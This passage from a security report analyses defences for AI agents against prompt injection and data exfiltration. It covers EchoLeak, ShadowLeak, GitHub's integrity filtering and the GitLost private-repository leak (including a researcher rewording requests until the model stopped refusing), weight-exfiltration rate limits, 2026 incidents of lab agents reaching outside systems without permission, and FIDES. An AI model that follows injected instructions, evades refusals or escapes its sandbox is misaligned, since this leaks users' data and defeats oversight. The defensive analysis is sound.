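Copilot's classifier and link filter failed because the attacker used wording and notation that they didn't detect. The content security policy worked as written, since the browser contacted a domain on the allowed list. But the policy didn't restrict the next step, in which the Teams service could contact any address on the internet.

An allowlist checks only whether

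host(request) ∈ permitted hosts.

Denning's rule for information flow is stricter, because it also covers the data:

label(data) ⊑ label(destination).

The destination's label must reflect everyone who can receive the data, including anyone the destination forwards it to. A service that will fetch any address a caller supplies must count as public, even if a trusted company runs it. Under that label, the browser would have refused to send a request containing the employee's confidential details.

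Many websites can pass an agent's data on to an attacker. Link previewers, translation sites and image resizers fetch addresses that someone else chooses. Cloud storage and code-hosting companies serve thousands of customers from the same domain, so a rule that lets an agent reach its employer's files may also let it upload to an attacker's account. A decrypting proxy can apply narrower rules, for example by permitting only one account or folder on a shared domain. Limiting the agent to requests that read data wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because loading an image is a read and the stolen data was in the image's address.

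A company's own gateway probably wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak. A business that uses Microsoft 365 has to allow Teams, so an allowlist would have let the browser's request through. A decrypting proxy with a data-loss scanner could have read the full URL and might have recognised an access key in it, but a sentence about an unannounced merger would have been harder to catch. The connection to the attacker's server then started inside Microsoft's network, where the customer couldn't filter it.

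Some attacks bypass the customer's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which browses the web at length to answer a question. A user had connected it to Gmail, where an email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request could be missing from the user's browser history and their company's monitoring. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. Customers can't put a gateway around an agent that runs in a vendor's data centre, so they depend on the controls the vendor offers.

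### Lockdown Mode and what it gives up

OpenAI announced one such control, Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, on 13 February 2026 (eWeek, *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection*, 2026). In June it began offering the mode on personal accounts, including free ones (Chowdhry, *OpenAI Introduces Lockdown Mode To Reduce Prompt Injection Data Exfiltration Risks*, 2026). OpenAI intends the optional mode for people who handle sensitive data. Its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what the mode changes.

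| Capability | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be stale or missing |
| Images in ordinary answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Files for data analysis | The user has to upload them |
| Memory, uploads and shared conversations | Unchanged |
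| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

Several of these restrictions address known attacks. An answer that loads no web images can't leak data the way Copilot's did, and turning off deep research removes the feature that ShadowLeak used. Cached browsing helps because reading OpenAI's stored copy of a page sends no live request to the site, so the site's owner receives nothing.

The mode most affects people who use ChatGPT as an agent. An analyst who relies on deep research loses the main feature she needs, while someone who uploads contracts for summaries will hardly notice the change. It also doesn't prevent prompt injection. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions in an uploaded file or a cached page can still distort an answer, and it doesn't guarantee that data can't escape through connected apps or undiscovered techniques. The help page has no measurements of how many attacks the mode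 stops.

Connected apps are the largest remaining gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when they conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises against any action in an untrusted app. For trusted apps, it considers adding or changing data to be high risk if an outsider might see the effect, and medium risk if only trusted people can. Judging apps by who could see the effect is better than using an allowlist of app names, because it takes into account where the data could end up. The administrator still has to make that judgment correctly for each app.

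Lockdown Mode is also more mandatory for some users than for others. The owner of a personal account can switch it off for a single chat, so an attacker could use an injected message to try to persuade the owner to do so. In a workspace, administrators assign the mode through a role, and its restrictions apply even if another role grants a capability it blocks. To regain that capability, a member needs a workspace owner to remove them from the Lockdown Mode role.

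OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a milder measure introduced at the same time, a warning label on riskier features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser. The label leaves the decision to users, who may stop noticing it, as people do with approval prompts.

### How much a rate limit can protect

A gateway can also cap how much data leaves per second, without reading any of it. This protects large files far better than small ones. Sending *S* bytes at *r* bits per second takes

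*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds.

A terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Transferring it at one megabit (10⁶ bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

| Data | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access key of 40 characters | 40 bytes | 0.3 microseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| Text of a long contract | 200 kilobytes | 1.6 milliseconds | 1.6 seconds |
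| Customer database | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

The access key fits into one web address, so any limit on outbound traffic that allows normal work will let it out. A limit can give defenders time to stop the theft of the weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of the model. If a security team takes half an hour to respond to an alert, a thief can copy 225 gigabytes in that time at one gigabit per second, almost a quarter of the model, but only 225 megabytes, or about 0.02%, at one megabit per second.

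The 93 days depend on some favourable assumptions. The limit has to cover all routes together, because ten separate connections at one megabit each would cut the time to about nine days. A thief could also store each weight with a quarter of the bits, at some cost to the model's quality, and finish in 23 days. Many rate limiters allow short bursts as well. In the common "token bucket" design, a sender builds up credit while idle, to a maximum of *b* bits, so the most that can leave in *t* seconds is

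*b* + *rt*.

A large burst allowance undermines a low rate if nobody includes it in the calculation.

A limit on outbound traffic must be high enough to let the model's own output through. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at roughly four bytes each, sends its customers 32 megabits per second, enough to move a terabyte in under three days. A thief who took over the whole stream would break the service and presumably attract attention, but one who hid the weights in a tenth of it could move a terabyte in about 29 days. A developer can reduce the number of computers that both hold weights and exchange data with customers, but can't eliminate this flow while selling access to the model.

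### What Anthropic discloses about its own limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company put limits of this kind around the systems that hold its model weights, as part of stricter safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other new measures, most of which followed established practice elsewhere.

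Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. More immediately, it said, setting limits required its engineers to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which made unusual traffic easier to detect. It also described the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. Anthropic did not publish a rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the 93-day calculation for Claude.

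Anthropic's bandwidth limits were still in place in 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page report, counts them among ten controls on weights. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten in the public version without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness. The safeguards as a whole are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the standard of stopping those attackers. It also expects thieves to become more motivated as it closes the easier ways of copying a model's abilities through normal access.

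Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Anthropic lists this as a result of a security drive it started in April 2026, when about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Blocking by default complements bandwidth limits because it leaves fewer routes for the limits to cover.

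### Changes after the 2026 laboratory incidents

In 2026, agents from several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reached outside systems from test or training environments without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by tightening network isolation, pausing some of their work and adding monitors that can lead to a running agent being stopped.

OpenAI moved programs that run untrusted or model-written code into stronger sandboxes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. It also redrew its network boundaries so that one compromised program can't by itself open a path to the internet or internal networks. Monitors inspect the model's internal activity, and automated investigators review anything unusual. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a high-priority alert is false, or they must pause the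 activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

Anthropic concluded that it had mostly relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside organisations that test its less restricted models to follow new rules. By default, a cybersecurity test should have no internet access except to the model's own interface. Testers should keep the access keys for that interface outside the environment and check the isolation before every evaluation. The only entry on this allowlist belongs to the company whose model is being tested, which makes it much harder to misuse than a general-purpose domain.

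A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that by the company's own account the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Zack Korman, chief executive of the security firm Embroidery, similarly criticizes OpenAI in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, saying the company had all the logs and still didn't catch its agents. In the same article, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer at NormCyber, advises companies to record what agents do in a log the agents can't alter, and to check the agents' claims against it. An outbound gateway can supply part of that log, since every permitted request passes through it, but a person or another program still has to read the log soon enough to act on it.

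## GitHub Agentic Workflows and its gateways

GitHub runs AI agents behind several gateways and keeps a log at each one. Its Agentic Workflows let a project's maintainers describe a chore in plain English, such as sorting new bug reports. An agent does the chore whenever something relevant happens in the project's repository, which stores its code and history. The agent runs on GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, usually on a virtual machine that GitHub discards after the job. Nobody approves the agent's commands as it works, and on a public project anyone with an account can write text that the agent may read. GitHub opened a technical preview in February 2026 and a public preview in June, and made the product generally available on 28 October, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

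### The containers around the agent

Programs in an ordinary Actions job share one machine and are all trusted, so any of them can read the credentials in the machine's environment variables and configuration files. That suits fixed scripts, but GitHub assumes in *Under the hood* (2026) that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will abuse its communication channels. GitHub's design, published in March 2026, therefore divides the machine into containers, isolated environments that share one kernel.

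| Container | Credentials inside | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | None | Runs the agent's loop, its shell and its code |
| Firewall | None | Passes web traffic to permitted domains only |
| API proxy | Key for the model provider | Forwards the agent's requests to the model |
| MCP gateway | Keys for the tool servers | Starts the tool servers and passes calls to them |

Kernel rules redirect the agent's web traffic to a proxy in the firewall container, which checks each domain against the workflow's allowlist. Before launching the agent, the setup program gives up its power to change those rules, as GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains. The agent sends tool calls through the same proxy to the MCP gateway, which forwards each call to a tool server in another container. The server for GitHub data holds an access token and offers the agent only functions that read data.

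The API proxy has the same confused-deputy problem as other credential proxies. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish between callers inside the agent's container, so any code running there can send it requests. A hijacked agent can't copy the model key but could presumably run up charges with it. Rojas reports a default cap of 1,000 AI credits, or $10, per run, which limits that loss.

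Coding agents also need compilers, interpreters and other software that is already on the host machine. Reinstalling it inside the container would duplicate work and require more domains on the allowlist. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the host's files, hides selected directories behind empty ones, and uses a "chroot jail" to make this view look like the whole disk. GitHub's documentation also describes a mode that leaves the home directory writable. On a developer's laptop, that would permit the startup-file attack that NVIDIA warns about, but a command planted in a startup file does little harm on a machine that GitHub deletes an hour later. Companies that run these jobs on their own long-lived machines have to arrange the clean-up themselves.

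### One triage run

Suppose a public project has a workflow that labels each new issue and posts a short reply. A maintainer writes the workflow as a text file, and GitHub's compiler turns it into an Actions job. In strict mode, the compiler rejects any workflow that gives the agent itself write permission or puts wildcard domains on the allowlist. A user then reports that the app crashes on long file names.

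1. A pre-activation job checks roles and deadlines and ends the run if a check fails.
2. An activation job cleans the issue's text. It disables @mentions so that they notify nobody, converts HTML tags to plain parentheses, replaces links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)", and cuts off anything beyond 0.5 megabytes or 65,000 lines.
3. The agent job starts the containers and assembles the prompt. The agent looks for similar issues through the MCP gateway, which removes any results below the workflow's trust floor.
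4. The agent requests the label "bug" and a comment asking which version the user has. Both calls go to a "safe outputs" server, which only records them.
5. The agent exits. A redaction step searches the run's files for exact copies of known secrets and masks them.
6. A detection job gives the recorded requests to another model, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. This model has no write permission and returns a pass or a fail.
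7. Fixed filters check that the workflow permits each kind of request, that the agent has stayed within its quota (three pull requests, for example), and that the text contains nothing the workflow forbids, such as web addresses.
8. A separate job with permission to write to issues publishes the label and the comment.

GitHub calls the arrangement from step 4 onwards "safe outputs". The agent stops before any of its requests take effect, whereas the email assistant's program ran each call as soon as the model produced it. The filters can therefore examine all the requests together, and the agent can't reword a request after a refusal. It also can't respond to the results of its own writes. For example, if it proposes a code change, it has exited by the time the project's automatic checks on that change begin.

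The detection job gives weaker protection than the fixed filters because its model reads text that a hijacked agent may have written. By default, it also uses the same AI engine as the workflow. In the documented design, a "fail" stops all writes, although GitHub also lets workflow authors send findings to review. The agent job saves its cache before the detector starts, and later runs can reuse it. A poisoned cache could reach the next run even when the detector blocks the current one.

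### Trust levels for issues and comments

None of these steps prevents a stranger's text from steering the agent. GitHub reasoned in March that it can block communication wherever it can log it, and later added integrity filtering, which removes untrusted items before the agent reads them. GitHub Next, the company's research group, explains the method in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* (June 2026). The filter gives each item an integrity level based on who wrote it and what the maintainers have done with it since, regardless of its wording.

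| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; trusted bots; everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from outside contributors, including first-time contributors to the project |
| None | Content from people new to GitHub or with no connection to the project |
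| Blocked | Content from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

The workflow's author sets a minimum level, and the gateway drops anything below it. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for agents that review or restructure code, "approved" for those that update documentation, and "unapproved" for triage. By default, GitHub applies "approved" in public repositories and no minimum in private ones.

This follows Biba's strict rule, which was impractical for the email assistant and has a similar drawback here. Many useful bug reports come from strangers, so a triage agent with a floor of "approved" would miss much of what it is supposed to sort. Lowering the floor lets the agent read those reports but also exposes it to any instructions hidden in them.

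Maintainers can also raise or lower individual items. The gateway works out an item's level in this order:

1. It sets a starting level from the author's role, or from the merge if there has been one.
2. It raises content from listed trusted users and bots to "approved".
3. It raises an issue or pull request to "approved" if a maintainer has given it an approval label.
4. It raises an item to "approved" if a maintainer has endorsed it with a reaction, such as a thumbs-up.
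5. It caps the level, by default at "none", if a maintainer has reacted with disapproval.
6. It refuses the item if the author is blocked, regardless of everything above.

For an author who isn't blocked, this comes to

level = min(cap, max(starting level, promotion)).

Promotions use the maximum, so they can't lower an item that has already reached "merged", and the gateway can apply them in any order. It applies the cap afterwards, so one maintainer's thumbs-down overrides another's thumbs-up. GitHub also offers refusal labels, which drop an item to "none" even if it has a trusted author or an approval label.

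### The guard and the monitor

The filter is built on decentralised information-flow control, or DIFC, which Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov introduced in 1997. "Decentralised" means many owners can define labels for their own data, whereas Bell and LaPadula's rules have one administrator and one scale of secrecy. In GitHub's version, each agent and item has two sets of tags. The secrecy set *S* records which private sources the data came from. The integrity set *I* records how much people have vouched for the data.

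An agent may read an item only if

*S*(item) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(item) ⊇ *I*(agent).

It may write to an item only if

*S*(item) ⊇ *S*(agent) and *I*(item) ⊆ *I*(agent).

For reading, *I*(agent) is the floor that the workflow's author chose. The agent must have every secrecy tag on the item, and the item must have every integrity tag in the floor. For writing, both conditions are reversed because data moves from the agent to the item. A public comment has an empty secrecy set, so an agent with any secrecy tag cannot write one. These conditions again follow Denning's ⊑ rule, where a larger *S* means more confidential and a larger *I* means more trustworthy.

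A guard attaches the tags, using rules specific to the service the data comes from. The GitHub guard, for example, tags a review comment by a collaborator as "approved". A separate reference monitor then compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. To connect another service, such as the issue tracker Jira, GitHub would write a new guard and keep the same monitor. GitHub Next notes that FIDES, the Microsoft design mentioned earlier, takes a similar approach.

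This keeps the monitor small, as Anderson's definition requires. But the monitor doesn't check whether the labels are right, so a bug that makes a guard produce a wrong label can let hostile text through, just as a bug in the monitor could. Each guard is also harder to verify than the monitor, because it has to keep up with a commercial product whose features and permissions change.

### How a newcomer's comment gets in

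Suppose a workflow in a public repository has a floor of "approved", and a first-time contributor comments on an issue to explain that the crash occurs only on Windows. Suppose also that the guard represents the levels with three tags, u, a and m, and that each level also includes the tags of the levels below it. Then "none" is ∅, "unapproved" is {u}, "approved" is {u, a} and "merged" is {u, a, m}. The agent's floor is therefore {u, a}.

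| Event | Tags on the comment | Contains {u, a}? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer posts it | {u} | No | Removed |
| A maintainer adds a thumbs-up | {u, a} | Yes | Admitted |
| Another maintainer adds a thumbs-down | ∅ | No | Removed |

The comment is public, so the secrecy condition holds throughout. The thumbs-up counts only if the project has switched on an optional feature and the person reacting is at "approved" or above, a requirement the project can change. The agent gets no notice that anything is missing from its results. The gateway logs the author, the tool call and the reason for each removal, so a maintainer can look for useful comments that the filter dropped.

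This thumbs-up is an endorsement in the information-flow sense. It is quick, and maintainers already use the button. But they use it to agree with people, so a maintainer who means "yes, I see this crash too" also lets the comment through to the agent.

The endorser may not have seen all of the text. GitHub's website doesn't display text inside HTML comment marks, and the activation job's cleaning step changes the brackets around that text but leaves the words. Authors can also edit a comment after it is endorsed, and GitHub's reference for the feature doesn't explain whether the endorsement still counts. If it does, an attacker could post something helpful, wait for the thumbs-up and then replace the text.

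### What an author's name can't establish

GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can fill a repository with malicious comments, and the filter will label them all "approved". The same account could presumably endorse other people's comments. The firewall, the container and safe outputs would still limit the damage.

An honest account can also post someone else's text. GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes Dependabot, which opens pull requests to update the outside packages a project uses. Those pull requests often quote the packages' release notes, written by people who may have no connection with the project. The guard assigns the pull requests "approved" because their author is a trusted bot.

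A similar problem can occur when one agent reads another's output. Suppose a triage agent with a low floor summarises a stranger's issue in a comment, and the bot account that posts the comment is on the trusted list. A documentation agent with a floor of "approved" could then read the summary, including any instruction that survived in it, because the label is based on the account that posted the comment and doesn't reflect what the triage agent read. Taint tracking would give the summary the join of the labels on everything the triage agent had read, so the summary would stay untrusted.

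Workflows can also fetch GitHub data in setup steps, before the agent starts. A second filter covers these steps, but it applies only the floor and the list of permitted repositories, not the lists of blocked and trusted users or the approval and refusal labels. If maintainers have blocked a collaborator whose account was stolen, a setup step could still fetch the thief's comments and leave them where the agent can read them.

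### GitLost

In June, GitHub Next also acknowledged that the system tracked secrecy labels without enforcing them, so the filter couldn't prevent leaks from one repository to another. The security company Noma Security published a demonstration of such a leak on 6 July 2026. Its researcher Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a workflow with four relevant settings:

- It started when someone assigned an issue to a person.
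- It read the issue's title and body.
- It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.
- It could post a comment on the issue.

The Noma team opened an issue in a public repository, worded as an ordinary request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent read a file from a private repository in the same organisation and posted its contents in a public comment. An outside attacker would have needed no password, code or access to the organisation. Levi reports that GitHub had safeguards against this, and that he got past them by varying the request until the model reframed its answer instead of refusing.

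The workflow had all three parts of the lethal trifecta, arranged as they were in the May 2025 exploit of GitHub's MCP server. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* credits that exploit to Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner. Agentic Workflows has many more controls than that server had, but most of them address other problems.

| Control | Effect on an attack like GitLost |
|---|---|
| Firewall | None, because the data leaves through GitHub's own comment feature |
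| Buffered writes | A delay, because the workflow permits comments |
| Secret removal | None, unless the private file contains a known credential |
| Detection model | Uncertain, because a model has to recognise the text as private |
| Floor of "approved" | Removes a stranger's issue if the agent fetches it through the gateway |
| Access to one repository only | Keeps the private file out of reach |
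| Enforced secrecy labels | Refuse the public comment |

The floor, which is "approved" by default for public repositories, may not cover the text of the issue that triggers a workflow. GitHub describes the filter as acting on requests for GitHub data, but the activation job passes the issue's text to the agent by a separate path. A workflow author who relies on the floor would need to check that it covers this text. The role check at the start of a run may not help either, because in Noma's test an automation, not the issue's author, triggered the workflow.

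The most direct fix was to limit which repositories the agent could read. GitHub Actions' default token covers only the workflow's own repository, so if an agent reads other private repositories, someone has normally chosen to give it a broader token. The filter's repository setting defaults to every repository the token can reach, so it doesn't narrow the agent's access unless the workflow's author changes it.

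Enforcing the write rule would have worked even with the broad token. Under GitHub's read rule, an agent can open a private file only if its secrecy set already contains that repository's tag. Call the tag p. A public comment's secrecy set is empty, and since

∅ ⊉ {p},

the monitor would refuse the comment however the attacker had worded the issue. It would refuse every other public comment by that agent as well, including harmless ones written before it opened anything private. An organisation that wanted both abilities would have to split them between two workflows, or have a person declassify each reply.

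Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the problem to the workflow's configuration. That is partly right, because a public triage agent rarely needs to read private repositories. But the platform had no working rule against giving such an agent that access, so an organisation had to notice the danger itself.

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, according to IT Magazine's *GitLost*. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that GitHub had not fixed the flaw in code or documented it, although GitHub Next's June post had described the general weakness. According to IT Magazine, Noma advises organisations to give agents as few permissions as possible, restrict what they may post in public, never treat user-written text as trusted commands, and separate that text from instructions before it reaches the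 model. The last measure is hard to achieve completely because the model receives both in one stream.

### The October release

The general release added controls relevant to this weakness. Agents can now run in micro-VMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels, and Rojas mentions "enclaves" intended to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. He takes this from other coverage of the launch and doesn't explain how an enclave works. It might enforce the secrecy rule or only store each repository's data separately, so the June limitation may still apply to workflows like the one in GitLost.

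Any scheme that bases trust on who wrote something remains vulnerable to stolen maintainer accounts. Rojas reports that workflow authors can require a person to review an agent's output before any write job runs. This helps against both weaknesses, because a reviewer might recognise private text in a comment bound for a public page or notice that a proposed change has nothing to do with the issue. But on a busy project, reviewers will face many such requests and risk the same approval fatigue as a developer at a terminal.

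GitHub lets authors create workflows with direct write permissions and custom jobs but treats them as separate trust boundaries. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the default protections don't cover them. For example, if a custom job publishes the agent's output with its own token, the safe outputs filters may never examine that text.

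## FIDES, a planner that checks labels before each action

GitHub's filter labels a comment by the account that posted it, so a stranger's words can be labeled trusted when an agent with a trusted account repeats them. FIDES, an experimental design from Microsoft, prevents this by passing labels on to everything an agent produces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES as a planner, the part of an agent's program that decides at each step whether to query the model, call a tool or answer the user. Ordinary code outside the model checks the labels before each tool call.

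FIDES is designed to defend against an attacker who can alter the emails, web pages and files that tools fetch, and can see the effects of some calls. It treats the user, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions as trustworthy, so it offers no protection against a hostile MCP server that puts instructions in its tool descriptions.

### Labels in the agent loop

The simplest version of the method adds labels to the ordinary loop:

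1. The program labels the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and public, unless someone has specified otherwise.
2. It sends the context to the model and gives the response the join of all the labels in the context.
3. If the response is a tool call, the program checks it against the policy for that tool. If the call fails the check, the program doesn't run it and tells the model, which can try something else.
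4. If the call passes, the program runs it. The result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and whatever data the tool read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label.
5. The program adds the result to the context, whose label becomes the join of its old label and the result's.

Because step 4 covers what a tool writes, a note the agent saves after reading a stranger's email is still untrusted when the agent rereads it. Some researchers try to relax step 2 by estimating which parts of the context influenced the response, but FIDES doesn't.

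A tool result can have several labels. For example, mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a program could label the address as trusted and the body of the email as untrusted.

### Sets of readers and writers

Two levels of confidentiality are too few for an office in which every document has a different audience. Costa and colleagues therefore also allow a label to be a set of people. For confidentiality, the set contains everyone who may read the data. Text derived from two documents may go only to people who may read both, so the join is the intersection:

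{Ana, Ben, Cem} ⊔ {Ben, Cem, Dina} = {Ben, Cem}.

For integrity, the set contains everyone who could have written to the data. Any of them may have influenced what the agent derives from it, so the join is the union:

{Ana, Ben, Cem} ⊔ {Ben, Cem, Dina} = {Ana, Ben, Cem, Dina}.

As the agent reads more, the set of permitted readers can only shrink and the set of possible writers can only grow. If it reads one file that only Ana may see and another that only Dina may see, nobody is permitted to read what it writes next.

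Someone has to supply the initial sets of readers. For email, Costa and colleagues infer them from the sender and recipient addresses. This misses anyone who was later forwarded the message, so the label is too strict, which is inconvenient but doesn't leak anything.

### Two policies

The first policy covers consequential actions, such as paying a bill or deleting an email. It permits a call only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted:

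label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument *n*) = trusted.

The second policy covers confidentiality. If *R* is the set of people who will receive some data and *S* is the reader set in its label, the program may send the data only if

*R* ⊆ *S*.

With the labels from the example above, the agent could post its text to a chat with Ben and Cem but not to one that also includes Dina.

The confidentiality policy alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. A stranger's email could still lead the agent to send Ben a document at the wrong moment, as long as Ben is allowed to read it. Under the first policy alone, the agent can send data to someone outside the reader set only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues treat this as robust declassification because they assume that a user who asks for such a transfer intends it. Enforcing both policies gives the strongest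 protection but also refuses the largest number of legitimate requests.

These checks cover data that the agent copies into a call, but not what an observer can work out from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy, the weaker property that covers copied data.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

With labels alone, the agent is nearly useless after it opens its first email, because the whole context becomes untrusted. FIDES gets around this with an idea from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. His pattern uses two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model has tools and sees only trusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the four steps are:

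1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model, which has seen only that name, asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts in the text.

An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which can't act on it. Willison still called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes software harder to write, and one mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker could also hijack the summary to tell the user to copy a block of scrambled text into the attacker's website.

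FIDES hides less than Willison's pattern does. Its program puts a result into a variable only when

label(result) ⋢ label(context),

that is, when adding the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can therefore see the trusted fields of an email and gets a variable name in place of each untrusted one. When it uses a variable as an argument, the program inserts the stored text along with its label. A trusted call can then have an untrusted argument, so a policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient and accept an untrusted message body.

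The planner can also read a variable with the `inspect` tool. This adds the variable's text to the context and its label to the context's label, so the agent may be unable to take consequential actions afterwards. Alternatively, the planner can use `query_llm` to ask a quarantined model a question and store the answer in a new variable.

### Answers that carry one bit

Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text to choose its next action. FIDES lets it specify the type of answer the quarantined model must return. The program enforces this through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format. A model restricted to "true" or "false" can't write out an instruction, even if the hidden text has fully compromised it.

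Costa and colleagues add the type to the label and order types by how much information they can carry:

true/false ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A true/false answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from *n* options at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options. Free text has no such limit. A policy can therefore refuse untrusted free text in a consequential action but accept an untrusted true/false answer. Accepting it is a form of endorsement based on the answer's small size, since nobody has checked whether it is correct.

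One bit can still decide something important. In one of the paper's example runs, the user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4, and the planner reads "true" before it makes the reservation. Anyone who could alter the rating could make the agent book the hotel. The bits can also add up, and the label doesn't show how many answers the planner has read, because the join of two true/false labels is another true/false label. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this, however, since the planner writes the questions and the attacker can affect only the answers.

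Later designs have kept the restriction. In *SPA* (2026), the quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the plan, and its reply must match a fixed format. For comparison, *MAS-Guard* (2026) includes a version of FIDES whose planner may read only true/false answers and choices from a list.

### Three requests about email

Costa and colleagues work through three requests to an office assistant.

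| Request | What the planner must learn from the emails | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Send the top three emails to someone on Slack | Nothing | Read the emails; send the variable |
| Send a summary of them instead | Nothing | Read the emails; have the quarantined model summarise them; send the summary's variable |
| Create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting | Yes or no | Read the emails; ask the quarantined model whether there is a request; inspect the answer; ask for the details; create the event |

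A basic planner can handle all three cases, but it reads the emails itself, so an injected instruction can influence its next call. FIDES makes the first two calls to Slack from a context with no untrusted text. In the third case, the context contains one untrusted bit, so the policy has to allow for that.

The first two requests are what the paper calls data independent. Let *D* be the set of possible mailboxes and Solutions(*d*) the sequences of tool calls and answers that would satisfy the request for mailbox *d*. The request is data independent if

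⋂ Solutions(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*,

which means that one sequence works for every mailbox. "Read the emails, then send the variable" does. The calendar request has no such sequence, because the agent should create an event for some mailboxes and do nothing for others. A planner that never looks at untrusted data can complete only data-independent tasks.

Even when FIDES works as intended, the attacker can corrupt the content. An email might instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent would send to the user's colleague. In the calendar example, the attacker could choose the time and the guests, because the second answer is not limited to one bit. Requiring trusted arguments would prevent both attacks, but it would also stop the agent from sending any summary of a stranger's email.

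### Successful injections on AgentDojo

The team tested the design on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Ji and colleagues later used for SEAgent. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. The team paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting and used an attack that names the tools the agent has. They ran each planner five times with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

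| Planner | Successful injections without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variable passing (never looks at untrusted data) | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
| Tool Filter (a model removes unneeded tools first) | 20 | Not tested |

Without checks, FIDES did no better than Tool Filter, because the planner could inspect a hostile variable and then continue acting. Even the basic planner allowed no injections once checks were added. The policies largely guarantee this result by refusing consequential calls from an untrusted context, so the test is more informative about usefulness than about security.

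The zeros also depend on how the team counted. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded 3 successful attacks for FIDES with checks and up to 20 for the other planners. The team reviewed these by hand and removed them for three reasons. Some were scoring errors, in which AgentDojo counted a call that the policy had blocked. In others, the agent did something the attacker wanted that the policy allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no guests. In the rest, the attack changed only the agent's text, for example by adding enthusiastic praise for a hotel. The second and third groups are successes from the attacker's point of view, so "0" means that no attack broke the chosen policies.

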